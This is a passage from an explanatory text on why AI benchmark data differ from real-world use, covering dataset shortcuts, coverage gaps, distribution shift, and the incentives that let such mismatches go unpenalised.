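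The source of a dataset is a good first clue to what it is missing. According to Bowman and Dahl, questions collected from a product's users are limited by what those users think the product can do. Experts tend to write examples of phenomena that experts already study. Crowd workers can produce a lot of data cheaply, but much of it is repetitive and easy.

### Hiding the crucial input

Researchers can test part of the validation argument by removing information that a system should need and seeing whether it still succeeds. In Schlangen's example, a system answers yes-or-no questions about pictures, and the right answer happens to be "yes" exactly when the question mentions a giraffe. A program could get every question right by looking for giraffe-related words, without processing a picture.

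The first large dataset for visual question answering, released in 2015, had patterns that let a program guess many answers without looking at the picture. *Making the V in VQA Matter* (Goyal, Khot and colleagues, 2016) reports that "tennis" is the right answer to 41% of the questions that begin "What sport is", and that a program that answers "yes" to every question beginning "Do you see a" scores 87%. The people who wrote the questions could see the pictures, so they asked whether there was a clock tower only when there was one.

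To repair the dataset, Goyal and colleagues showed workers a question, its answer and 24 pictures similar to the original. The workers picked a picture for which the question still made sense but had a different answer. A system without access to the pictures gives the same answer both times, so it must get at least one wrong. The table gives accuracy in percent on the original and the balanced data.

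| System | Original data | Balanced data | Balanced data, after retraining on balanced data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "yes" | 27.38 | 24.04 | 24.04 |
| Question only | 48.21 | 41.40 | 43.01 |
| Best system with the image | 60.36 | 54.22 | 59.14 |

On the original data, the best system with the image was about 12 points ahead of the question-only system. After retraining on the balanced data, which had about twice as many examples, it was 16 points ahead. Balancing the data therefore made the image matter more, but the question-only system still scored far above the 24% scored by always answering "yes". One reason is that workers could not find a suitable second picture for 22% of the questions.

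Some of the remaining patterns are facts about the world. For instance, workers struggled to find a picture in which the banana was not yellow. Answering "yellow" without looking is a shortcut if the benchmark is supposed to test vision, but in an application it would usually be right. The clock-tower pattern, however, came from the way the questions were collected. Blind users of an app that answers questions about photographs would also ask about things that aren't there. The missing-information test detects both kinds of pattern but does not distinguish between them.

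For SNLI, a large natural language inference dataset, crowd workers read a sentence, the premise, and wrote three more, called hypotheses: one definitely true given the premise, one possibly true and one definitely false. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses without their premises. It classified 67.0% of them correctly, while always choosing the most common class would have scored 34.3%. Workers had often used a negation in the false sentence and a general word such as "animal" in the true one. Their instructions may have encouraged the general words, since the example about two dogs running through a field gave "There are animals outdoors" as the true sentence.

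In the same year, *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018) applied the test to ten datasets and argued that the answer to an interesting inference problem should depend on both sentences. Verification could not have found the problem in SNLI because, as Gururangan and colleagues point out, such patterns do not make any particular example incorrect. They also warn against simply deleting the easy examples, because removing every contradiction that contains "no" would make that word a clue to the other two classes. They prefer to balance the clues across the classes.

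In *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, Niven and Kao (2019) checked whether a dataset tested the task it was meant to test. A system receives a claim, a reason for it and two further statements, and has to pick the statement that makes the reason support the claim. Guessing would get 50% right. The language model BERT got up to 77%, three points below untrained people. But BERT also reached 71% when trained and tested without the claim and the reason, because words such as "not" were more common in the correct statements. Niven and Kao added a copy of every item with the claim negated and the right answer switched, which made such words equally common in correct and incorrect statements. On this version, which still fit the original task description, BERT's best result was 53%.

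Some builders of newer datasets run the test themselves. *SEA-NLI* (2026), an inference dataset about Southeast Asian cultures, reports that models given only the hypothesis score 21% to 29%, below the random baseline of 33.3%.

### How to read a test without images

Current models make these tests harder to interpret because they have learned so much and answer so readily. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) gave four frontier models the questions from six image and video benchmarks without the images. On average the models kept 70% to 80% of their usual accuracy, often describing images they had not been given. This ratio overstates the problem because it includes lucky guesses. One of the benchmarks consists of yes-or-no questions about medical scans, where random answers would be right half the time. A model that scored 80% with the scans would keep more than 60% of that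 accuracy by guessing at random.

The result of another experiment by Asadi and colleagues is harder to explain by luck. They trained a small text-only model on the questions and answers of a chest X-ray benchmark, without the X-rays. On held-out questions, it beat every frontier model they compared it with and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average.

Running a model on the same tasks several times helps separate luck from knowledge. For *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a test of visual reasoning, researchers ran GPT-6 Astra three times on all 522 tasks with the images and videos removed. It passed 67 tasks at least once but only four all three times. Prompt wording also affects the results. Asadi and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 did worse when they told it the image was missing and asked it to guess, so a test with that instruction may understate how much a model can do without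 the image.

Lucky guesses can also distort attempts to repair a benchmark. Asadi and colleagues cleaned three benchmarks by deleting every question that any of three models had answered correctly without the image, which removed about three quarters of the questions. With five answer options, at least one of three models guessing independently would be right on $1 - 0.8^3$, or 49%, of the questions, so many of the deleted questions may have been sound. The remaining questions are also ones that these particular models tend to get wrong. On the cleaned version of a microscopy benchmark, GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% with the images, which is worse than random guessing.

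Yuan and colleagues reduced the role of luck by averaging accuracy over eight answers from each of five models. They then removed items with an average accuracy above 50%, or above 80% for yes-or-no questions. Even so, this removed 40.7% of the items. After further filters for items that were too easy or defective, average scores were 20.3% lower, but the ranking of 27 models hardly changed. The experiment by Asadi and colleagues compared only three models, and their rankings changed on two of the three benchmarks.

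A dataset can still be flawed even if a model scores poorly without the images. In *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared two video and image benchmarks on which a text-only model initially did about equally badly, VSI-Bench (25.5, counting only its multiple-choice questions) and MMStar (24.2). They then trained the model on the text of four fifths of each test set and scored it on the rest, rotating until they had scored every question. It gained 13.6 points on VSI-Bench but only 5.4 on MMStar. VSI-Bench's questions come from templates, and more than half of its counting questions have the answer "2". A developer who trains a system on similar questions could raise its score without improving its vision.

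Brown and colleagues also made a version of VSI-Bench without the most predictable questions. On this version, the score of a model trained on similar data fell from 44.7 to 32.0 without the video, and from 57.1 to 48.7 with it. Deleting the same number of questions at random didn't widen the gap between the two scores, so the gap widened because of which questions were removed. But the filtering removed 85.7% of the medium-difficulty questions about relative direction and only 2.3% of the easy ones. Anyone who filters a dataset to remove shortcuts should therefore check again what it covers.

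### Finding what the dataset leaves out

A coverage check compares the parts of a task with the items that test them. A benchmark's name is little help, because a "poetry" benchmark may contain no haiku. *BenchBrowser* (Diddee, Yauney and colleagues, 2026) describes a search tool for this purpose. The user enters an intended use, such as writing functions in Go, and a language model drafts three sample test questions. The tool searches more than 20 collections of benchmarks for the items closest in meaning to the samples, and a language model then discards those that are clearly off topic.

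Diddee and colleagues looked for gaps by keeping the general skill fixed and varying one feature of it. When they searched for items about writing a function in Python, a language model judged 86.7% of the results relevant, compared with 74.1% for C++, 28.6% for Java and 10.0% for Go. A high "programming" score on such items is therefore mostly evidence about Python. The gap was smaller for fiction, with 75.9% for fantasy stories and 51.7% for historical ones.

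These percentages describe search results, so they do not mean that 10% of all programming items are in Go. They may also be low because the search missed some items, but a keyword search produced the same pattern. The relevance judgements are less certain. For uses that already had a dedicated benchmark, people gave the search results an average rating of 0.58 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the language model gave them 0.88. Only the language model rated the results used to compare Python and Go.

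Matching the topic may not be enough either. The tool found items about Hinduism in two benchmarks, one made up of multiple-choice factual questions and the other of texts to continue. Models that ranked near the top on the factual questions could rank almost last on the continuations. Someone checking coverage should therefore look at both what each item is about and what it requires a system to do.

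Whether a gap in a dataset is a fault depends on the task description. A dataset with no Go code can represent the task "write Python functions" well, but it represents the broader task "write functions" poorly.

### A sound dataset and one user's data

A dataset can pass all of these checks and still be a poor guide for a particular user. Suppose an image description benchmark has accurate sentences and pictures of every common subject, and no system succeeds on it without the pictures. A wildlife reserve wants software to describe what its cameras record at night, but few of the benchmark's pictures will be dark and blurred, with half an animal at the edge of the frame. There is no reason to expect more of them, because "describe this image" also covers weddings and street scenes. Schlangen's giraffe pictures might even be a better test for the reserve.

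Freiesleben and Zezulka express the general point as $M \wedge A \rightarrow I$, meaning that a measurement $M$ supports an inference $I$ only together with some assumptions $A$. The hospital would have to assume, among other things, that its recordings resemble the benchmark's in the ways that affect how well the systems work. If the evidence for an assumption is weak, Freiesleben and Zezulka recommend narrowing the inference, in this case to recordings like those in the benchmark. To claim more, the hospital would have to examine its own recordings.

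## Finding where benchmark data differ from the data met in use

Most differences between a benchmark's data and an application's inputs come from decisions the benchmark's builders made, often for sensible reasons. Knowing those decisions helps users work out where to look for these differences. Users also need to identify the kind of mismatch they have found, because they can correct some kinds with the benchmark's own data and others only by collecting more.

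### Decisions that shape the data

Benchmark builders tend to use whatever data are easy to get. Paullada and colleagues quote a data scientist as saying, "if it is available to us, we ingest it." For images, the easiest source was the web, and most builders searched it in English, as ImageNet's creators did. *Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?* (DeVries, Misra and colleagues, 2019) points out that an English search on a site like Flickr misses photographs tagged in Hindi, which may look different even when the words translate exactly, as with photographs of Indian and American weddings.

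Datasets collected this way cover some places far better than others. DeVries and colleagues mapped the origin of the Flickr photographs in three popular image datasets, ImageNet, COCO and OpenImages. Relative to population, all three had far too few photographs from Africa, India, China and South-East Asia.

Builders also discard items, commonly those on which too few annotators agree. Paullada and colleagues trace the differences between ImageNet's original test set and the rebuilt one largely to the exact agreement threshold, since different thresholds produced "vastly different datasets". A strict threshold is likely to remove blurred and borderline pictures, but an application has no such filter, and the wildlife reserve's night cameras, for example, will send every frame.

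Sometimes benchmark builders pay people to write the inputs. For SQuAD, crowdworkers read a paragraph from Wikipedia, wrote up to five questions about it and gave the answers. Someone with a real question usually hasn't just read the answer, so they can't borrow the paragraph's wording. They may also ask something the paragraph doesn't cover, whereas every question in the first version of SQuAD had an answer in the text.

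A benchmark can use real users' questions but omit the conversations in which such questions arise. *Towards Ecologically Valid Research on Language User Interfaces* (2020), a critique of how researchers collect data for systems that people talk or type to, lists single-turn interfaces among five common departures from realistic use. Two of its examples are MS MARCO and Natural Questions, which both took their questions from search engine users. A benchmark made of isolated questions contains no follow-ups that depend on an earlier exchange. For example, a parent who has asked an assistant about a medicine might then ask, "and for a four-year-old?"

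### Four kinds of mismatch

As before, $P$ is the source of the benchmark's input-answer pairs, and $Q$ is the source of the application's. Each source determines how often an input $x$ occurs, written $P(x)$ or $Q(x)$, and which answer $y$ counts as correct for it, written $P(y \mid x)$ or $Q(y \mid x)$.

Sometimes only the frequencies differ. The benchmark contains every kind of input that the application receives, and the right answers are the same, but $P(x) \neq Q(x)$. This was the case for the customer with nine times as many words from meetings as from audiobooks. As in that example, users can correct the mismatch by reweighting the benchmark's error rates to match their own mix. They have to count their inputs but don't need new reference answers. The correction assumes that inputs of each kind are about equally hard in the benchmark and in the application.

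The right answer for the same input can also change, so that $Q(y \mid x) \neq P(y \mid x)$. For example, one customer may want every "um" in a transcript and another may want none. Reweighting the items does not help, because each is still marked against the wrong answer. The inputs remain usable if someone supplies new answers. Occasionally a program can do this, for example by deleting the hesitations from the AMI meeting transcripts. But it can't restore hesitations that a transcriber left out, so someone would have to listen to the recording again.

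Some inputs met in use may be missing from the benchmark altogether, so $Q(x) > 0$ where $P(x) = 0$. The benchmark then provides no error rate for them to reweight. Users can guess the error rate from similar inputs, but they need new data to check the guess.

Finally, the application may involve a different task, as when the hospital needs a list of drugs and doses instead of a transcript. The hospital then needs different reference answers and probably a different metric, even if the recordings are the same. There is no sharp line between a different task and a change in what counts as the correct answer, but extracting only the drugs goes beyond a transcription convention such as leaving out "um".

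A drop in performance can mix several of these. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) gives a way to separate the effect of different inputs from the effect of different right answers. Its example is a model that is 70% accurate in West Virginia, where its data came from, and 61% accurate in Maryland. Write $r_P(x)$ for the model's expected error on input $x$ when the right answers follow $P$, and $r_Q(x)$ when they follow $Q$. The two can be compared only on inputs that occur in both places, so the method defines a shared distribution $S$ over those inputs. The total change in error is then

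$$R_Q(f) - R_P(f) = \big(\mathbb{E}_S[r_P] - \mathbb{E}_P[r_P]\big) + \mathbb{E}_S[r_Q - r_P] + \big(\mathbb{E}_Q[r_Q] - \mathbb{E}_S[r_Q]\big).$$

The first term is the effect of moving from the benchmark's inputs to the shared inputs. The second is the effect of right answers differing between the benchmark and the application on the shared inputs. The third is the effect of moving from the shared inputs to the application's inputs, including any that the benchmark lacks. A user with the benchmark and unlabelled inputs from the application can estimate only the first term, because the other two contain $r_Q$, and estimating $r_Q$ requires right answers from the application.

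### Photographs and questions from elsewhere

DeVries and colleagues at Facebook AI Research tested how well object recognition systems recognized objects from places underrepresented in image datasets. They used Dollar Street, a collection of photographs of household items from 264 homes in 54 countries that includes each household's monthly income, adjusted for local prices. Removing abstract classes such as "most loved item" left 117 classes. They ran five commercial systems, from Amazon, Clarifai, Google, IBM and Microsoft, as available in February 2019, and a sixth system trained only on public data. Annotators judged whether any of a system's top five guesses matched the item.

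Accuracy was about 10% lower for households with incomes below $50 a month than for those with incomes above $3,500, and this pattern held for all six systems. Accuracy was also about 15 percentage points lower for items in Somalia or Burkina Faso than for items in the United States. Some objects looked different from their Western equivalents, and others were in unfamiliar places, such as toothbrushes in homes without a bathroom. Microsoft's system labelled some soap in Nepal as food, cheese, bread, cake and sandwich.

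Most of this looks like a problem of rare or missing inputs, but a few of Dollar Street's classes are defined by an object's function. In poorer homes, "refrigerator" may refer to the pots and pans that people use to cool things. A system that answers "pot" has recognized the object but gets no credit, because the right answer has changed. *Culture Affordance Atlas* (2025) describes how the collection was relabelled to separate objects from their functions. A straw mat that Dollar Street files under "bed" now also has the object label "straw mat" and the functional description "object used for sleeping". DeVries and colleagues do not say how much of the gap comes from such classes. All their annotators were based in the United States, which could also have affected the results, although the researchers thought the effect was very small.

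Better models have not closed the gap. *Does Progress On Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Real-World Generalization?* (2023) used two large global photograph collections and found that advances on ImageNet brought 2.5 times as much progress on standard benchmarks as on generalization across geography. The best models of the time made geographic disparities nearly three times worse. *STAMP* (2026) presents a method for predicting how well image models will handle new data. The models it favours do better for every group, but the accuracy gains are still larger for higher-income households.

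Researchers working with text have changed the source of the data while keeping nearly everything else fixed. In *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020) built four new test sets for SQuAD, a benchmark in which a system reads a passage and picks out the words that answer a question. They used the original instructions, worker qualifications and hourly pay (adjusted for inflation), and took the passages from Wikipedia, the *New York Times*, Reddit posts and Amazon product reviews. They then tested more than 100 systems from the SQuAD leaderboard using F1, which measures the overlap between a system's answer and a reference answer on a scale from 0 to 100. On the new Wikipedia passages, systems scored within 1.5 points of their old results on average, so rebuilding the test set made little difference by itself, whereas scores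 changed more on passages from the other sources.

| Source of passages | Average drop for systems | Average drop for people |
|---|---|---|
| *New York Times* | 3.8 | 0.1 |
| Reddit | 14.0 | 2.9 |
| Amazon reviews | 17.4 | 3.0 |

The last column gives the scores of the researchers themselves, who had each practised on 500 examples and so were not typical readers. But their scores show that a careful reader could answer the new questions.

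Miller and colleagues then checked whether the new sources had more of the questions that systems find hard. They worked out each system's score for each type of answer, such as numbers, people and adjective phrases, and reweighted those scores to match the mix in the new test set. This explained only a small fraction of the drop. Grouping the questions by how much their grammar differed from that of the answer sentence explained little more, and grouping them by the type of reasoning they required explained almost none of it. Most of the drop therefore occurred within the categories. For example, a system could do well on questions with numerical answers when the text came from Wikipedia but badly when it came from product reviews.

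This result is discouraging for anyone who hopes to correct a benchmark score by reweighting. The mix of answer types was similar in all the test sets, so a user who compared only that would have concluded that the data matched. The study may also understate the mismatch with real use, because crowdworkers wrote all the questions. Shoppers reading reviews would have asked their own questions, and the study did not test how the systems would have handled those.

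### Work that benchmarks leave out

In medicine, many of the tasks that people want help with have had no benchmark. *Benchmark datasets driving artificial intelligence development fail to capture the needs of medical professionals* (Blagec, Kraiger and colleagues, 2022) catalogued 450 datasets for medical language processing from a literature search in November 2020. It counted 205 as benchmarks, meaning that other researchers could get the data and there was a clear scoring method. Of the 135 benchmarks with clinical relevance, 117 tested technical steps such as extracting information from clinical documents. Only 18 tested tasks that clinicians or patients would themselves want done, such as answering a question about an X-ray.

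They compared this catalogue with an earlier study in which healthcare practitioners rated the activities they would like to automate. Of the 15 most wanted activities that language technology could plausibly help with, 11 had no directly relevant benchmark. These included entering patient data, scheduling appointments and developing treatment plans. Processing X-rays and other medical images had the most benchmarks, nine, but was the least wanted of the 15. Even the directly relevant benchmarks contained questions that no doctor would ask, such as "What is not pictured in this image?"

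Privacy explains part of the pattern, as Blagec and colleagues acknowledge. Hospitals can't easily publish their records, and the catalogue excluded private test sets. It is also six years old, so newer benchmarks may have filled some of the gaps. Where a gap remains, the benchmarks test different tasks from those met in use, and adjusting a score on X-ray questions can't produce an estimate of how well a system schedules appointments.

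Benchmarks for AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps with tools such as a web browser, also cover occupations unevenly. In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) sampled 10,288 of the 72,342 tasks in 43 of these benchmarks and used GPT-5 to map them to a US government database of 1,016 occupations. GPT-5 agreed with human annotators about 90% of the time in a check of 90 examples. The tasks were overwhelmingly in computing and mathematics, a field with 7.6% of US employment. Management accounted for 1.4% of the mapped examples, although the researchers estimate that 88% of its work is digital. For legal work the figures were 0.3% and 70%. The researchers attribute the imbalance to "methodological convenience", because benchmark builders favour work where the task is easy to state and the result is easy to check.

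Employment is a rough measure of how agents are used, because the mix of jobs in an economy is not the mix of requests that people send to agents. A firm that wants a coding agent, for example, has no use for legal tasks. Wang and colleagues also point out that software skills may help agents with other kinds of work. The figures are more useful for showing which users will find few relevant benchmarks. Even a law firm that finds a legal benchmark knows only that its tasks relate to law. Many benchmark tasks are simplified versions of real work, and 27.0% of the benchmark tasks in the study required only one skill.

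Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements*, used research on public administration to work out what one type of user, a government office, would need from a benchmark. The tasks should be realistic, occur in the public sector and be linked as steps of a process, and the results should cover cost and fairness between groups of people. A language model checked more than 1,300 papers on agent benchmarks against these criteria, and none met them all. Eight benchmarks had public-sector tasks with linked steps, on subjects including courts and climate finance. Only one paper, from any sector, reported both cost and fairness.

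Cost and fairness are results to report, so a benchmark could fail these criteria even if its data were suitable. The researchers also labelled 54 papers themselves and found that the model was generally more lenient than they were, so they think it is unlikely to have missed a benchmark that met all the criteria. The model was more lenient on realism and linked steps, but it classed only 15.2% of papers as relevant to the public sector, compared with 23.5% for the annotators, so it may have overlooked some suitable benchmarks. Hardly any of those could have met all the criteria anyway, because papers so rarely report both cost and fairness.

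### Comparing a benchmark with one's own logs

Organizations that already run an application can compare its inputs directly with those in a benchmark. *LLM Benchmark-User Need Misalignment for Climate Change* (Liu, Xie and Jiang, 2026) is a good example. It compares 6,070 questions about climate change that people had asked chatbots with 3,083 questions from ClimaQA, a benchmark that language models generated from textbooks. A language model labelled each question by topic, by what the person wanted and by the form of answer they would expect.

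Atmospheric science's share of the benchmark was about 63 percentage points larger than its share of users' questions. Climate policy and the energy transition, which users often asked about, were almost absent from the benchmark. As many as 60% of the benchmark's questions asked for a fact, roughly 40 points more than among users, who more often wanted advice or help with writing. Most of the benchmark's questions called for a single value, a brief statement or a multiple-choice answer, while users mostly expected paragraphs and lists. To check whether these differences in purpose and form came from the difference in topics, Liu and colleagues repeated the comparison for atmospheric science alone. Both differences remained, so changing the mix of topics would not have fixed the benchmark.

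Software can compare two sets of texts without the effort of labelling them. Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, tried several automatic measures on WildChat, a public log of conversations with OpenAI's models. They compared samples of 1,000 opening messages, and used random samples from the whole log to find the score to expect when there is no real difference. MAUVE, which runs from 0 for very different texts to 1 for very similar ones, separated the samples best. Random samples scored 0.96, samples from different groups of users 0.61, and samples from different places 0.05.

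A low score is a warning, but it does not indicate how much performance will suffer. Seegmiller and Preum also compared the answers of models trained on messages from a different source than the test with those of models trained on messages from the same source. When the two sources differed in time, MAUVE averaged 0.54 and the mismatched models lost 44% of the comparisons. When they differed in user group, the messages were slightly more alike, at 0.61, but the mismatched models lost about 87%. In *Why External Validity Matters for Machine Learning Evaluation*, Liao, Taori and Schmidt (2022) discuss external validity, which is how far a result on one dataset holds on another. They note that a statistical distance cannot replace knowing, for instance, that moving from simulated to real data is usually harder than moving to a new location.

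The result also depends on which log the benchmark is compared with. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) compares AdvBench and HarmBench, two collections of harmful requests for testing a model's safeguards, with 9,089 ordinary user queries. On a measure of shared vocabulary, the benchmark prompts had an average similarity of 0.18 to each other and 0.057 to the users' queries. The paper concludes only that the benchmarks do not represent ordinary traffic. They could still be close to what real attackers write, and a safety tester would need a log of attacks to find out.

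A hospital that wants to know whether a speech benchmark suits its dictated notes could proceed as follows.

1. Draw a random sample of recordings from every department and keep each one whole. (For a chatbot, this means whole conversations. Liu and colleagues and Seegmiller and Preum used only opening messages, which hides every follow-up question.) If a kind of recording makes up 1% of the total, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one, since $1 - 0.99^{300} \approx 0.95$.

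2. List the features that could affect errors before looking at the benchmark. For dictation these might include the medical specialty, the speaker's accent, the microphone, background noise and the number of drug names.

3. Label the hospital's recordings and the benchmark's with the same instructions, preferably mixed together so that the labeller doesn't know which is which. If a language model does the labelling, have people check part of it, one feature at a time.

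4. Split the hospital's own sample in half at random and compare the halves. This gives a rough idea of how large a difference can arise by chance.

5. Compare the share of each kind of recording in the two sources. A kind that occurs in both but in different proportions is a difference of frequency. A kind that occurs only in the hospital's sample is missing from the benchmark, at least as far as the labels can tell. Then repeat the comparison within the most common kinds, as Liu and colleagues did with atmospheric science.

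6. Ask the hospital's typists to transcribe some of the benchmark's recordings by their own rules. Where they consistently depart from the reference transcripts, the right answer has changed. If the doctors say that they wouldn't use a transcript at all, the hospital needs a different task.

7. Transcribe a small number of the hospital's recordings of each important kind, run a system on them and compare its error rates with those for the same kinds in the benchmark. *Towards Ecologically Valid Research on Language User Interfaces* recommends starting with realistic test data for a practical reason, which is that testing takes far less data than training. If the error rates clearly differ within a kind, the labels have missed something important, as the answer types did for SQuAD, and reweighting the benchmark will give the wrong figure.

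## Why mismatches go unpenalised

A system can do badly on inputs that matter in practice and still come first on a benchmark, because most benchmark scores are averages and a rare kind of input barely affects an average. Suppose a test for voice assistants has 1,000 spoken commands, 980 from adults (group A) and 20 from children (group B). The table shows the percentage of commands that two systems understand, assuming that each is as accurate for adults and for children at home as in the test.

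| | System 1 | System 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Adults (group A) | 95 | 93 |
| Children (group B) | 40 | 90 |
| Whole test, with 2% of commands from children | 93.9 | 92.9 |
| Household with 30% of commands from children | 78.5 | 92.1 |

System 1 wins the benchmark by a point, although it misunderstands most of what children say to it. In the household it would lose by nearly 14 points. If children give a share $q$ of the commands, System 1's lead in percentage points is

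$$2(1-q) - 50q = 2 - 52q,$$

which reaches zero when $q$ is about 3.8%. Anyone whose users include more children than that should prefer System 2.

The average also affects what developers choose to work on. Raising System 1's accuracy from 40% to 90% for children or from 95% to 96% for adults would add one point to its benchmark score. In the household, the first improvement would add 15 points and the second only 0.7. If the test included no children, failing on every command from a child would not lower System 1's score.

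### Why held-out data don't reveal the problem

Held-out test data can expose memorization, but not a skew that the training and test data share. Benchmark builders often collect one dataset and split it at random, so if children give 2% of the commands in the dataset, they give about 2% in each part. Training usually reduces a system's average error, and learning to understand so few children barely lowers that average. The test gives children the same small weight, so it barely penalises a system that misunderstands them.

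When training and test data share a skew, a system can score higher by learning the wrong thing. Paullada and colleagues mention systems that detected pneumonia in chest X-rays from markers specific to particular hospitals. If one hospital has more pneumonia patients and supplies X-rays for both training and testing, recognizing its marker raises the test score. A system that looked only at the lungs might rank lower, even though the marker would be useless at a new hospital.

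*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) argues that the vast majority of machine learning benchmarks use test data from the same source as the training data, and that a good result on such a test cannot show whether a system has acquired the intended ability, because shortcuts often produce good results too.

One possible answer is to give the training and test data different skews. *Investigating Biases in Textual Entailment Datasets* (2019) found similar biases in the training and test sets of natural language inference datasets, and recommended splitting the data so that patterns learned in training would not help in the test. VQA-CP did something similar for visual question answering by redistributing an existing dataset's questions between training and test. But according to Paullada and colleagues, randomly generated answers did well on the new version, so changing a skew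 on purpose can create another pattern to exploit.

Test data from a different source are a stronger check, but two sources can have the same weakness. In *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) examined question-answering models trained on SQuAD. For five known shortcuts, such as picking an answer that appears near the question's words in the passage, they measured how much each model's accuracy fell on questions where the shortcut didn't work. They then ranked the models by how little each relied on shortcuts, and compared this ranking with the models' rankings on SQuAD's held-out questions and on five other datasets.

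On a scale where 1 means that a dataset ranks models in the same order as a ranking by how little they rely on shortcuts, and 0 means that the two rankings are unrelated, SQuAD's held-out questions scored 0.70. NewsQA scored slightly higher, at 0.75, but SearchQA scored only 0.25 and Natural Questions 0.09, so these two outside datasets were much worse than ordinary held-out data at identifying the models that relied least on shortcuts. New models that the researchers trained on the outside datasets relied on the same types of shortcut. Those trained on TriviaQA and SearchQA lost about five times as much accuracy without the shortcuts as a model trained on SQuAD. The study could test only for known shortcuts, so all six datasets may share others.

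### How often researchers compare benchmarks with realistic settings

Benchmark designers can check directly for a mismatch by comparing systems' benchmark results with their results in a more realistic setting. The designers of a medical exam benchmark, for example, might check whether the systems with the best scores are also the most helpful to doctors in practice. Bean and colleagues recorded how often designers make such comparisons. They started with 46,114 articles published at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search and a language model narrowed these to 522, and 29 experts read those and kept the 445 that introduced a suitable benchmark.

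The experts found 23 benchmarks (about 5%) with a comparison to a more realistic setting and 308 without one. They judged another 119 to be already realistic. The main text of the review gives the share compared with a more realistic setting as 31.2%, but this seems to include the benchmarks that were already realistic.

These counts are rough, since two reviewers who independently coded a sample of the articles agreed on this question only 58.5% of the time. The figure of 119 also looks too high, given how few of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. A benchmark can be realistic and still have the wrong mix of inputs for a particular user. Even if every command in the voice assistant test were a real recording from someone's kitchen, System 1 would still score higher.

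In 53.4% of the articles, authors presented some evidence that their benchmark measured what it was supposed to, for example by arguing that its design captured what users wanted. But the 308 benchmarks without a comparison suggest that reviewers at leading conferences rarely insist on one. The review doesn't cover benchmarks that companies release without peer review, which face even less outside scrutiny.

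### What practitioners get from benchmarks

People who build products have a stronger reason to care about mismatches, because their customers notice the failures. For *More than Marketing?* (2024), Hardy, Reuel and colleagues interviewed 19 people in the United States who worked in research, product development or policy and had either used benchmarks or decided against them. In all three fields, people used scores to compare models, but a bad score mattered more than a good one. One interviewee called a very poor result a "hammer blow" that could end a project. Good results were seldom enough to settle whether to release a product. A software developer had seen colleagues make minor code changes because of a benchmark, but had never seen a launch decision depend on one.

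Interviewees' satisfaction with a benchmark depended on how closely it matched their work. Those who developed speech recognition systems found benchmarks useful because word error rate measures much of what they want to improve. Someone who worked on medical benchmarks complained that multiple-choice questions did not reflect how clinics work. It is sensible to treat a bad score as a warning and a good one as inconclusive, but this would not have flagged System 1, which scored well on its benchmark.

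Van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Results-Actionability Gap*, spoke to another 19 practitioners, who were building products on existing language models in early 2025. Some used leaderboards to narrow down their choice of model. None reported using a broad benchmark suite such as MMLU to evaluate the finished product, and one described such suites as "bordering on useless" for that. A developer of a healthcare speech system said that a single wrong word could negate an entire clinical report. Such an error would hardly change an average over thousands of words. These teams relied much more on their own informal trials, user feedback and expert judgement.

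Developers of AI agents often do without benchmarks too. In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) studied 20 teams with agents in production or pilot use. Fifteen had no benchmark set and relied instead on user feedback, monitoring and A/B tests, which compare two versions of a product on different users. The other five had built their own benchmarks, mostly from existing material such as support tickets. In regulated fields, where there is little public data, collecting and labelling examples could take months.

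Teams that test on their own data may well discover that a highly ranked model fails their users, but this doesn't change the model's public ranking. Pan and colleagues found that teams' own benchmarks were too specialized for others to reuse easily, and one of Hardy and colleagues' interviewees kept datasets private so that no model developer could train on them. Other companies may never discover the failures. *AlphaEval* (2026) reports a survey of 27 companies with AI products, in which 63% had low confidence that model updates improved their products and about 70% left testing to developers as a side task. All of these samples are small, and the interviewers recruited partly through professional networks, so the studies are better evidence of why practitioners distrust benchmarks than of how many do.

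### Incentives in publishing and marketing

Researchers need good scores to publish. One of Hardy and colleagues' interviewees said an academic paper "won't get published" if its method doesn't beat the benchmark. Another thought conferences were likely to reject a paper presenting a new benchmark dataset because it contained no new method. A doctoral student who spends a year collecting more representative test data may therefore find it harder to publish than one who gains half a point on the old test.

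Companies also use scores in their marketing. According to *Benchmarking is Broken* (2025), some reportedly spend hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to reach the top of a benchmark. Reiter, in *Do LLMs cheat on benchmarks* (2025), argues that companies selling language models have noticed that their valuations rise when they report good results but do not fall when "obscure academics" question those results. He contrasts them with ordinary software developers, who do not want to get around their own tests because the tests help them make a better product. Reiter gives no figures for the effect on valuations.

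*The Benchmark Trap* (2026) recounts two cases that show how much a good score can be worth to a company. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, said that the results for the company's Llama 4 models were "fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. OpenAI advertised its o3 model with a score on FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics benchmark, after secretly funding the benchmark's creation. Both cases concern whether the scores can be trusted, not whether the test data resembled anyone's use.

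A company can also benefit from influencing what a benchmark contains. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) describes a firm that can pay to change the weights a benchmark gives to different aspects of performance. The firm gains by shifting weight towards its own strengths, and it gains more if a lot depends on the score or if the benchmark is easy to influence. The maker of System 1, for example, would want children to remain at 2% of the test, and could keep them there by donating more recordings of adults. But this is a deduction about incentives and doesn't show how often companies act on them.

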